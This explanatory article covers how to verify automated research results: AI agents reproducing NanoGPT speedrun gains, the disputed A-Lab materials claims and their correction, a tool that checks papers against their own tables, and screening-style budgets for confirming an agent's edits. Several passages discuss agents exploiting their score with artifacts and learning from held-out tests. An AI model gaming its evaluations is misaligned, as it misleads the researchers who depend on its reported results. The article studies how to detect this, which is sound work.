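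Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% at best with all three hints. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it wrote buggy code when it attempted the more complex changes.

The agent did worse when it had to build on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second speed-up when it started from the human code, so shortcomings in its own earlier code were limiting its later results.

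Agents have improved since then. METR (2026) considers the speedrun useful for tracking this improvement because it allows a comparison with human progress over time. In Prime Intellect's August 2026 trial of 18 models, the agents had no internet access and no description of the better methods. The best, Claude Fable 5, lowered the number of training steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the latest claimed human record of 2,600. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap and GPT-5.5 only 8%.

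This is a large advance on the 2025 results without hints, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Prime Intellect counted training steps, let some agents work for more than a week, and reported each model's best run. The winning recipes used techniques similar to those in published research, which the models may have learned about in training. The trial is therefore better evidence that agents can rediscover improvements than that they can faithfully follow a written description.

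A failed replication is stronger evidence against a claimed improvement when the agent attempting it reliably reproduces real ones. Suppose a claimed improvement has a 50% chance of being real, and the agent appears to confirm 5% of false ones. If the agent reproduces only 40% of real improvements, a failed attempt lowers the chance that this one is real to 39%. If it reproduces 90% of them, a failure lowers the chance to about 10%. A team can estimate this reliability by testing the agent on several improvements the team has already confirmed, as Zhao, Magka and colleagues did with the speedrun records.

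Even a competent attempt tests only one version of an idea. Prime Intellect makes this point about the negative results in its trial, and reports that the stronger agents returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by retuning an optimizer setting it had already explored under an earlier recipe.

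## Checking what is claimed: the A-Lab dispute over new materials

Even when a gain holds up with new seeds, code and data, researchers may credit it to the wrong cause or present a known technique as a discovery. Chemists argued over both mistakes in the case of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 novel materials in 17 days, but critics replied that none of them was new.

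### How the A-Lab makes and identifies a material

The A-Lab makes inorganic solids by mixing powders and heating them until they react. To choose targets for *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) started with compounds that the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures, marks as theoretical because they are missing from the main catalogue of known crystals. The team kept compounds that were predicted to be stable, or very nearly so, and dropped any with toxic, radioactive or very rare elements. It also dropped compositions that appeared in a standard handbook or in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. Of the 432 candidates left, 146 were predicted to be stable in air, and the team chose its targets from these.

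For each target, machine-learning models trained on published recipes suggested up to five combinations of starting powders and a temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, dried the mixture and heated it for four hours. A robot arm then took the cooled, ground sample to an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan. If the target made up less than half of the sample, a planning algorithm proposed another recipe. The lab tried 353 recipes in all, and about 30% produced their target.

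The scan uses X-ray diffraction. Regularly spaced atoms scatter X-rays into peaks at particular angles, so each kind of crystal has a characteristic pattern. A mixture produces the overlapping patterns of all the crystals in it. In the A-Lab, a neural network trained on simulated patterns identified the crystals in each sample. A second program then carried out a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

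A screener would notice two weaknesses in this design. The refinement checks the neural network's answer against the same X-ray scan, so it is not an orthogonal assay. The lab also tried an average of about six recipes per target and stopped working on a target once the software reported success. If the software wrongly detected the target in, say, 3% of failed attempts, six failed attempts would give a 17% chance of at least one false success.

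### The critics' four objections

The *Nature* paper claimed 41 successes from 58 targets (71%). Soon after it appeared, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticized the analysis on social media. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full review. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

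The critics examined 43 compounds, including two that the A-Lab team had finished by hand. The team had classified seven of the 43 as making up less than half of their samples. The critics sorted the problems with the other 36 into four types.

| Objection | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
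| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The team identified the compound correctly, but it was already known | 3 |

Some compounds had several of these problems, and 35 of the 36 had at least one.

A poor fit matters because a strong peak that the model doesn't explain may come from something else in the sample. Without knowing what else is there, a chemist can't say whether the target makes up more than half of the sample. The critics also thought half was too low a standard. Chemists who report a new material normally try to make it nearly pure, partly because they need to measure its composition, and measuring a mixture gives only an average.

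The most common objection concerns how the atoms are arranged. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions. In a disordered one, two elements share a set of positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because the calculations behind it cannot place a fraction of an atom at one position. Many real compounds are disordered, so an ordered version of one can look like a new material in the database. A laboratory has made something new only if the atoms take up the predicted arrangement.

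### Mg₃NiO₄, and a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians

One of the clearest examples is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. The predicted material is ordered, with the two metals in separate positions in the crystal. But magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and can mix in any proportion, with the metals scattered at random. Chemists have studied these mixtures for years.

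The ordered and disordered versions should give different X-ray patterns. Ordering the metals would add peaks, including one at about 21.1 degrees, and the measured pattern has no such peak. The A-Lab team fitted a disordered structure to the data, although its paper claimed the ordered one.

The spacing of the atoms gives further evidence. In a random mixture of the two oxides, the width of the crystal's repeating unit changes almost in proportion to the nickel content. It is 4.2140 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab team's structure had a width of 4.2031, so the share of nickel among the metal atoms should be

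(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

which is very close to the intended quarter. The sample apparently had the right composition, but it was a known kind of mixture. It was also one of the two compounds finished by hand, after the robots' attempts had failed, so automation was not the only source of error.

For other compounds, X-ray diffraction cannot settle whether the A-Lab made something new. One target was Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, an oxide of tin, antimony and lead. In the 1980s, chemists had reported a disordered compound, Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, with the same elements in the same proportions. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered target and the known disordered compound have nearly identical diffraction patterns. Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's data with the known compound and some tin oxide.

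The critics argue that chemists should not claim a new material when a known one explains the data. This is a sensible default, but it does not prove that the tin and antimony in this sample were disordered. More broadly, they object that the A-Lab looked only for evidence of the target and did not try to explain each pattern with known compounds.

### The defence and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered Palgrave's first comments in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". He also posted new data, which VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes as evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. Such evidence is useful because it is independent of the X-ray patterns, but it can't resolve the most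 common objection, because ordered and disordered Mg₃NiO₄ contain the same elements in the same proportions.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach was worthy of a high-level journal, but that a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the lab had made.

In *Author Correction*, which the journal published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, but "not necessarily new to science". The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The team also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers examined the new analysis.

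| | 2023 paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | Not reported | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

The total fell from 58 to 57 because the team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, that had been in the platform's training data by mistake. That left 40 reported successes. The manual analysis confirmed 36 and was inconclusive for four, whose patterns resemble those of other known compounds. Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* gives the software a misattribution rate of 12%, which matches the loss of five successes out of 41. But one of those five was the compound removed because of the training data error, and the other four may still be correct.

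The new analysis included the check the critics had wanted. For each sample, the team looked for known compounds that could explain the peaks and compared their fit with the target's. In all 36 confirmed cases, the team got a satisfactory fit only when it included the target. This is better evidence than the original automated fits, but it still comes from the same scans. Many samples also contained large amounts of by-products.

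The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version with the same composition and crystal structure. By that standard, a random mixture with the composition Mg₃NiO₄ is a success, and the paper still lists it as one of the two successes that the team finished by hand. The team's claim that the A-Lab made most of its targets and the critics' claim that it discovered no new materials could therefore both be true.

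It is unclear whether the critics accept the correction. In it, the A-Lab group concedes much of their argument about novelty, but the critics may still disagree about samples they interpreted as other compounds or mixtures. The broader definition of success does not resolve those cases. According to Dairaghi, the A-Lab group has since published a method that flags ambiguous X-ray results for a person to review.

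### New to whom?

"New to the platform" is a weaker claim than "new to science", but it is still worth testing. If the models' training data contained no recipe for a compound, making it shows that the models can plan a synthesis without copying the answer. Chemists may have known the compound for decades, just as a held-out test question can have a known answer. Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ failed this weaker test too, in a materials version of data leakage.

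The corrected A-Lab paper acknowledges that the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many of its targets. The team had checked several sources, but a search can miss a known material that is listed with a different structure or as a mixture with a variable formula. Leeman and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims a new material to explain how it differs from known ones, and to demonstrate the order of the atoms if that is the only difference.

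A related dispute concerns GNoME, a system for predicting crystals that Google DeepMind announced on the same day as the A-Lab results in 2023. GNoME proposed 2.2 million crystal structures and classed about 380,000 of them as stable. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small fraction of the predictions and noticed the same problem with ordered versions of disordered compounds. They didn't estimate how common the problem was, so their remark is a reason for a systematic check but doesn't show that most of the predictions are wrong.

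Outside laboratories have independently made 736 of the predicted structures, about 0.2% of the stable ones. That percentage is a poor measure of the success rate because nobody has tried to make most of the others. A prediction can still be useful before anyone makes the material, as long as people don't count it as a discovery. Dairaghi describes a smaller project at the Toyota Research Institute in which an algorithm screened a long list of possible oxides. The researchers chose six to make and reported one new crystal.

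The A-Lab case suggests three questions for any automated result.

| Question | For a material | For an ML gain |
|---|---|---|
| Is it what the researchers claim? | Does the sample contain the named compound, with its atoms arranged as described? | Did the program use the method and settings described, and do they account for the score? |
| Is it new? | Is the same compound known under another formula or in a disordered form? | Is the same technique known under another name? |
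| To whom? | The platform or chemists in general | The agent or ML researchers in general |

The last question is harder to answer for an agent built on a language model. The A-Lab team knew which recipes its models were trained on and still overlooked one target. Few outsiders can check what a language model was trained on, so the winning recipes in Prime Intellect's speedrun trial, for example, are only weak evidence that an agent can invent something.

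A sensible novelty check for an ML technique would follow the critics' advice to chemists. The researcher would name the closest published method, state how the new one differs, and run both under the same conditions. If they score the same, the new part may be unimportant, like a predicted atomic order that nobody can detect.

### Papers that disagree with their own code and tables

To establish what an ML result is, it can be enough to compare the paper with its tables and code. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a tool that automates part of this work. An AI agent first translates a claim into a precise condition, such as "method A scores higher than method B on these four datasets". Ordinary code then checks the condition against the reported numbers. The possible verdicts are that the claim holds, the evidence contradicts it, or the evidence is inconclusive.

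In one case, ARATest found that a peer-reviewed paper and its released code use different values for a setting called the temperature. The paper introduced MMD-FUSE, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. He and colleagues had an agent run the test with both values on 4,000 matched pairs. The test found a difference between the datasets 4.15 percentage points less often with the paper's value than with the code's (95% interval 3.0 to 5.3).

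The interval excludes zero, so the two settings behave differently. But the researchers had decided in advance to treat them as equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero, and it extends slightly beyond that, so they recorded the result as inconclusive. The effect could matter in practice, because in other runs of the released code the test detected the difference about 20% of the time, and a loss of 4 points would be roughly a fifth of those detections.

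The MMD-FUSE code reproduces a result from the paper exactly, and three other checks of its behaviour held up. But someone who wrote a new program from the paper's description would get a less sensitive test and might wrongly blame the idea. Rerunning the existing code would never reveal this problem.

ARATest also found sentences that contradict tables in the same paper. One paper claimed that its method, APT, trained a language model 8.4 times as fast as a rival, but the training times in its table, 5,128.3 and 592.1, give a ratio of 8.66. The claimed figure matches a table in an earlier version of the paper and was probably left over from it. Another paper claimed a gain of 3.14 points where its table gives an average of 2.44. Both research teams confirmed the errors. Carelessness is a more likely explanation than a search for impressive numbers, because the first error understated the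 result and the second exaggerated it.

These errors came from a collection of 243 claims in 33 research records, most of which AI had compiled from published papers. He and colleagues could express only 54 of the claims faithfully and connect them to reported evidence. Of these, 32 held, eight were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Four of the eight violations came from mistakes in the compiled records, not the original papers. In one record, the software had swapped two column headings. A violation is therefore a reason to check the source, much as a PAINS alert is a reason to test a compound.

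Fixed code was far more reliable than a language model at the final comparison. The researchers planted 553 faults in tables from two papers, and ARATest found all of them, while two language-model judges given the same evidence found 342 and 319. The comparison depends on a correct translation of the claim, which is the harder part, and AI systems rather than people reviewed those translations. ARATest also can't check whether the numbers in a table are right, so a paper with leaked evaluation data could still agree perfectly with its own table.

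### When the original researchers grade an agent's work

Some claims can't be checked by comparing numbers alone. A reader has to judge whether the experiments support the conclusion and whether the conclusion adds anything to earlier work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave this job to people who had spent months on the same questions.

They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for calls to the model and a separate budget for experiments. One of the original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. Because the original findings were unpublished, the agent could not have found them online or learned them in training.

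The agents did all the engineering without technical help, apart from one fix to the software that ran them. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They also supplied code to reproduce every result, and the researchers found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented any data. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

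One task was to detect when a model for tabular data is given data it is not suited to. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this "a huge leap". The individual experiments may have been correct, but they supported a much narrower claim.

Novelty was also a problem, though apparently a smaller one. Nguyen saw no original positive contribution and thought much of the work repeated earlier studies, but he scored the paper higher for originality (2 out of 4) than for quality (1). The other paper, on the personalities that language models adopt, got 3 for originality and 2 for quality.

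The agents had been warned about many of these faults. An AI reviewer noted that testing six hand-designed signals could not show that no signal would work. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding qualifications instead of running a better study. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

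This study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures, so a fault in the first agent's software is a less likely explanation. They released the reviews so that others can judge them.

Both reviewers found something interesting in the agents' work. In the personality study, the agent trained models on a narrow set of answers that had the style of a harmful assistant without the harmful content. Earlier research found that narrow training on harmful answers can make a model misbehave much more widely. Training on the style alone did not have this effect. Kirgis and colleagues describe this result as counterintuitive and potentially interesting.

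## Dividing a verification budget, and where the comparison with screening fails

A review by the original researchers, like the ones Kirgis and colleagues arranged, takes too much expert time for more than a few results. A team whose agent reports dozens of gains has to rely on less demanding tests and decide how much effort to put into each. Every test rejects some real gains, so the team also has to decide how many it is willing to lose.

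### A worked example with 700 edits

Suppose an agent tries 700 edits, as many as in Karpathy's longer run. In this invented example, 14 edits truly help, 7 are reproducible artifacts and 679 do nothing. The first test passes 80% of the edits that help and 5% of those that do nothing. Artifacts raise the score just as real gains do, so 80% of them pass too.

The team retests every hit with fresh seeds and data, at the same error rates. It then runs a counter-screen that catches 90% of artifacts and passes 95% of everything else.

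| Stage | Real gains left | Artifacts left | Edits with no effect left | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 14 | 7 | 679 | 2% |
| First test | 11.2 | 5.6 | 34.0 | 22% |
| Retest | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 59% |
| Counter-screen | 8.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 81% |

These are averages, so a typical campaign would end with eight or nine of the 14 real gains and about two false ones.

More retests could not replace the counter-screen. Real gains and artifacts pass a retest equally often, so retesting can never raise the share of real gains among the results that pass above 14/(14 + 7), or 67%. A second retest would bring that share to 66% and leave only about seven real gains.

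The retest also has to be independent. Suppose a third of the 34 useless edits that passed the first test did so because they happened to suit the selection set. If the retest used the same data, 80% of those might pass again, and the share of useful edits among those that passed both tests would be 38% instead of 59%.

In the example, 70% of the first hits fail the retest, but real screens vary too much for any single figure to be typical. *Machine Learning Assisted Hit Prioritization for High Throughput Screening in Drug Discovery* compiles 17 public data sets with confirmatory tests. The share of false positives was 11% in one and 91% in another.

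The starting share of 2% would be high for a drug screen. Most screens report hit rates well below 1%, according to *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery*, and one screen against an opioid receptor found 51 active compounds among 284,220. An agent's proposals may succeed more often than compounds from a random library. If 70 of the 700 edits helped, the first test alone would give a true share of about 60%.

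### The order of the tests

The first test and the retest each take one short training run per edit, and the counter-screen takes five because it needs several seeds. Following up the hits takes about 126 runs if the retest comes first and about 297 if the counter-screen does. The final list is the same on average in either order, because each test still passes the same share of each kind of edit.

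The retest removes 70% of the first hits, while the counter-screen would remove only 14%. By the rule given earlier, the counter-screen should go first only if it uses less than about a fifth as much of the budget as a retest. A fingerprint search or a rescoring of saved outputs may use that little.

The wrong order adds only about a fifth to the campaign's total runs, because the first test has already used 700. The number of hits followed up can matter more than the order.

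### Pricing the gains that the tests lose

Screeners usually decide how many hits to confirm by setting a tolerable false discovery rate. Swamidass, Bittker and colleagues (2010), in *An Economic Framework to Prioritize Confirmatory Tests Following a High-Throughput Screen*, object that this ignores the economic context. They propose looking at the marginal cost of discovery, roughly what the next confirmed hit would cost.

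In the example, the team could loosen the first test until it passed 10% of useless edits instead of 5%. If the scores are normally distributed, it would then detect 89% of real gains instead of 80%. The team would follow up 36 more edits, use 51 more runs and finish with 0.9 more real gains. That is about 56 runs per extra gain, compared with an average of 97 over the whole campaign, but the share of real gains in the final list would fall from 81% to 72%.

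To decide whether this is worthwhile, the team has to assign a value to a missed gain. Screening researchers have done this with invented units. *Maximizing gain in high-throughput screening using conformal prediction* adds 400 units for each hit and subtracts 6, 10 or 14 for each compound tested. If 10 units are subtracted, testing breaks even when one compound in 40 is a hit. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* describes Eve, a robot that chooses which compounds to test, and models its benefit as the money saved by testing fewer compounds minus the cost of missed hits.

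Suppose each real gain in the example is worth 100 runs. The retest loses 2.2 real gains and uses another 51 runs, for a total loss equivalent to about 275 runs. It removes 33 false edits, so it is worthwhile only if a false edit does more than about eight runs' worth of harm. The counter-screen removes about four false edits, which raises that threshold to 29 runs. An edit that does nothing may fall below both thresholds, while an artifact that misleads the agent for the rest of the campaign could easily exceed them.

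This calculation treats all 14 gains as equal. *Utility-Aware Screening with Clique-Oriented Prioritization* (Swamidass, Calhoun and colleagues, 2011) points out that some confirmed hits are worth more than others, and that this should affect which hits a laboratory tests. The largest ML gains are also the easiest to detect, so the gains that fail are probably worth less than average.

### Molecules do not respond to the assay

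The example fixes the number of artifacts before the search begins. That is reasonable for a compound library, because recording a molecule's score does not change the molecule. An agent, however, chooses its next edit after seeing the last result. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a loop that keeps an edit only if it beats the current best, and reports that this rule observably affected the hypotheses the agent later proposed.

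If the agent discovers a trick that raises the score without improving the program, it may try variations of it. Suppose the next 700 edits still contain 14 real gains, but 28 artifacts instead of seven. The true share after the retest falls from 59% to 31%, and after the counter-screen from 81% to 72%. A team therefore can't rely on an artifact rate it measured early in the search. The extra artifacts make counter-screens more important but don't change the value of repetition.

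The agent must not learn from the tests meant to check it. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a system that keeps held-out examples and their scores out of the agent's memory and all later research decisions. If a held-out result guides a revision, the revision needs a new held-out evaluation. The same should apply to counter-screens, since an agent that sees which edits fail could find artifacts that pass.

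The contrast with chemistry is only partial. Chemists use assay results to choose which analogue to make next, and can end up increasing a compound's interference with the assay. They can also adapt a method to its test. Stein, Yang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Property-Unmatched Decoys in Docking Benchmarks* that tuning a docking program only to separate known binders from decoys can create false confidence in how it will perform on new molecules.

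### Docking and the molecules that exploit the score

Docking also provides the closest chemical parallel to an agent that exploits its score. A docking program can rank billions of molecules that nobody has made, and chemists then make and test perhaps a few hundred. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found that the scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily as the library grew. The very best scores improved faster than the rest, but they came from errors in how the program calculates the score rather than from an unusually good fit to the protein.

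In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor, more than 98% of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. These artifacts almost disappeared below the top 100,000. They differ from ordinary scoring errors, which affect molecules throughout the ranking, and are too rare to show up in the small trials chemists run beforehand.

Lyu and colleagues give an example in which one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact of this kind, so a library of a million contains ten and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A laboratory that can test only the top 100 molecules would waste a tenth of its tests with the smaller library and all of them with the larger.

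The same can happen with edits. If 1% of an agent's edits are artifacts that outscore every real gain, 700 edits will include seven artifacts and 7,000 will include 70. A team that promotes only its top ten would have room for three real gains after the shorter search and none after the longer one.

One remedy is to spread the tests over the ranking. Lyu and colleagues simulated picking 20 molecules from each of five bands, from the top 100 down to the top million. For the larger libraries, this cut the share of artifacts among the picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%. An ML team could similarly promote some edits with good but not exceptional scores. This would be a poor strategy if luck had raised the highest scores only slightly, because those edits would still be the best candidates.

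Another remedy is to rescore the top molecules with a method that has different weaknesses. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this on 128 high-ranking molecules docked against AmpC. Rescoring flagged 39 as probable artifacts, and none of them detectably inhibited the enzyme, while 57% of the other 89 did. According to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), one alternative rescoring method caught at most 24 of the artifacts and wrongly flagged nine molecules that do bind, while a more demanding calculation caught 37 and flagged no true binders.

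*On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens* (Sindt, Bret and Rognan, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. Eight rescoring methods were applied to ten lists of hits that laboratories had already tested, and none reliably separated binders from inactive compounds across all ten. The two findings are compatible, because spotting a large disagreement between two scores is easier than ranking molecules that look plausible by both methods. For ML, this strengthens the case for using a second metric to catch suspicious edits, but gives little reason to rely on it for the final decision.

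Larger searches can still be worthwhile. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares screens of 2.6 billion and 7 million molecules, and the larger screen led to considerably more potent compounds. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller screen. Also, the troublesome molecules in docking are in the library from the start, whereas an ML agent can create new troublesome candidates as it learns.

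### Some artifacts are useful under narrow conditions

A screener never wants a dark well for its own sake, but an ML team may want a lower loss even if its cause is unexpected. Garry's List includes one kept edit from autoresearch that halved the text in each batch, which let the program take more training steps in its five minutes. The New Guard ran 127 such experiments on a laptop graphics processor and found that only changes that made the model faster helped.

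These gains may vanish in a longer run or on another machine, but they are real for someone who trains under the same conditions. A leaked score, by contrast, does not measure how the program will perform on new data under any conditions.

A narrow gain still needs repeat tests and held-out data. Transfer tests and some counter-screens are less conclusive, because a failure may limit the claim without refuting it. If three of the seven artifacts in the example were really narrow gains that the team could use, the counter-screen would discard 2.2 useful edits on average, almost as many as the 2.3 true artifacts it would remove. Recording the conditions under which each edit helps would avoid some of this loss.

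### Small gains can add up

A screening laboratory may need only two or three good chemical families, so it can often miss a hit without much harm. But ML gains can build on one another. METR puts the total improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun at 31-fold, of which ideas imported from elsewhere account for 6.7-fold, adapted ideas for 3.0-fold and invented ones for 1.6-fold. Spread evenly over the 77 records, the 31-fold improvement comes to about 4.6% per record. A rule that rejected every gain below 5% would probably have blocked much of the progress.

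Suppose each of the 14 real edits in the example makes training 1% faster and the gains multiply. All 14 together would shorten a 1,000-hour training run to 870 hours, while the 8.5 that survive would shorten it to about 919. Losing the other 5.5 therefore adds about 49 hours to every training run. The campaign took 69 hours, at five minutes per run. If the campaign and the training runs use the same hardware, looser tests could soon save more compute than they add.

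Filters that reject candidates without testing them can lose even more. *Skill-File-Guided Virtual Screening* reports that PAINS and similar filters removed 43% of 1,000 compounds known to act on one receptor and 53% of 9,829 decoys. This raised the share of active compounds only from 9.2% to 10.9%. The decoys were not known assay artifacts, so this is not a fair test of PAINS filters' intended use, but the loss of active compounds is large.

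Small gains weaken the case for strict thresholds early in a search, which fits Hu and Tang's finding that strict acceptance rules did not beat greedy ones. However, most later rewrites in their loops did harm, whereas a typical inactive compound has no effect. An edit that lowers the true score by one standard deviation of the noise would pass the example's first test only about 0.4% of the time, compared with 5% for an edit that changes nothing. Harmful edits would therefore produce fewer false hits than ineffective ones, but each false hit would do more damage.

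Testing the combined program becomes more valuable, because the number of runs needed to confirm a gain falls with the square of its size. Confirming ten equal gains together takes about a hundredth as many runs as confirming one of them. A team still needs leave-one-out pruning to find out which edits helped.

### Repeats become expensive at scale

Retesting a drug hit costs little compared with the screen that found it. *Stem cell-based approaches for developmental neurotoxicity testing* mentions costs upwards of $1.50 per well. At $1.50 per well, screening 200,000 compounds would cost $300,000, and repeating the test on 1,000 hits would add $1,500.

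An ML team testing edits on a small model is in a similar position. But if each run took 16 hours, like those of Zhao and colleagues, the example's 826 runs would take about 18 months on one eight-accelerator machine. Runs on larger models would take longer.

High training costs therefore weaken the repeat test most and make checks that need no retraining more attractive, because rescoring saved outputs costs the same however long the model took to train. A team can also test only the combined survivors on a larger model, as Karpathy did, but a single large run doesn't show how much the result would vary if the run were repeated.

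### Continuing a search and publishing a claim

The right standard depends on what happens if the result is false. Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, models an editor who gains 1 from publishing a true claim and loses ℓ from publishing a false one. The editor should publish if the probability that the claim is true is at least

ℓ / (1 + ℓ)

By the same rule, a team could keep an edit after the example's first test if the harm from a false edit is less than about 0.28 times the value of a real gain. The limit rises to 1.45 after the retest and to 4.1 after the counter-screen.

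An error may do little harm while a search continues, because the team can remove a bad edit later. Screeners reason similarly. *A Triple High Throughput Screening for Extracellular Vesicle Inducing Agents* describes a screen that kept compounds if more than 40% of the cells survived, because chemists can often reduce a compound's toxicity later.

A published error can mislead people who have no reason to look for it. If such an error does 19 times as much harm as a true claim does good, publishing is worthwhile only when at least 95% of the claims are true. The figure for the example's final list is 81%. Most of its false results are edits that do nothing, so another retest would help more than another counter-screen. The retest would raise the true share to 94%, still just short of the threshold, and retain about seven of the 14 real gains. The team could keep using the longer list in its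 own search while it checked the shorter one further.

Publishing also tempts researchers to choose flattering tests. Suppose a paper reports three successful checks, each of which a true claim passes 80% of the time and a false one 5%. If the researchers ran only those three, a claim that started with a 50% chance of being true is now almost certainly true. If they ran 100 and would have published with any three successes, the chance is only about 53%, because nearly 90% of false claims would also pass at least three. Sekeres suggests that the editor choose some checks at random after the researchers submit. A single success on such a check would raise the claim's chance of being true from 50% to 94%. These calculations assume that the checks are independent and that everyone agreed on the list of reasonable checks beforehand.

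That list can be long. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that running one more configuration may take only seconds and cost pennies, and that researchers can defend many choices of prompt, model version and scoring rule. Many of these choices don't appear in the published paper, which is a reason to record the plan before seeing the results.

The cost of an experiment may also affect how strict a journal should be about multiple tests. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2026), Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus argue that corrections make sense to the extent that research costs do not rise with the number of hypotheses. Something like a Bonferroni correction is appropriate if all the costs are fixed, and no correction is needed if every hypothesis adds the same cost. This would support stricter rules for an agent's cheap searches than for expensive training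 runs. But the argument is about incentives, and a good result from an expensive run can still be due to chance.

*Conformal Kelly* (2026), a study of investment strategies, discloses much of what a reader needs to judge an agent's search. The agent scored about 200 configurations on 1,511 days of market data, and the log records 33 decisions on whether to keep or discard an experiment, of which 18 were to keep. The paper acknowledges that its error intervals do not account for this search. It argues that a large disclosed search followed by a small, sealed and preregistered test is more credible than an undisclosed human search of the same size.
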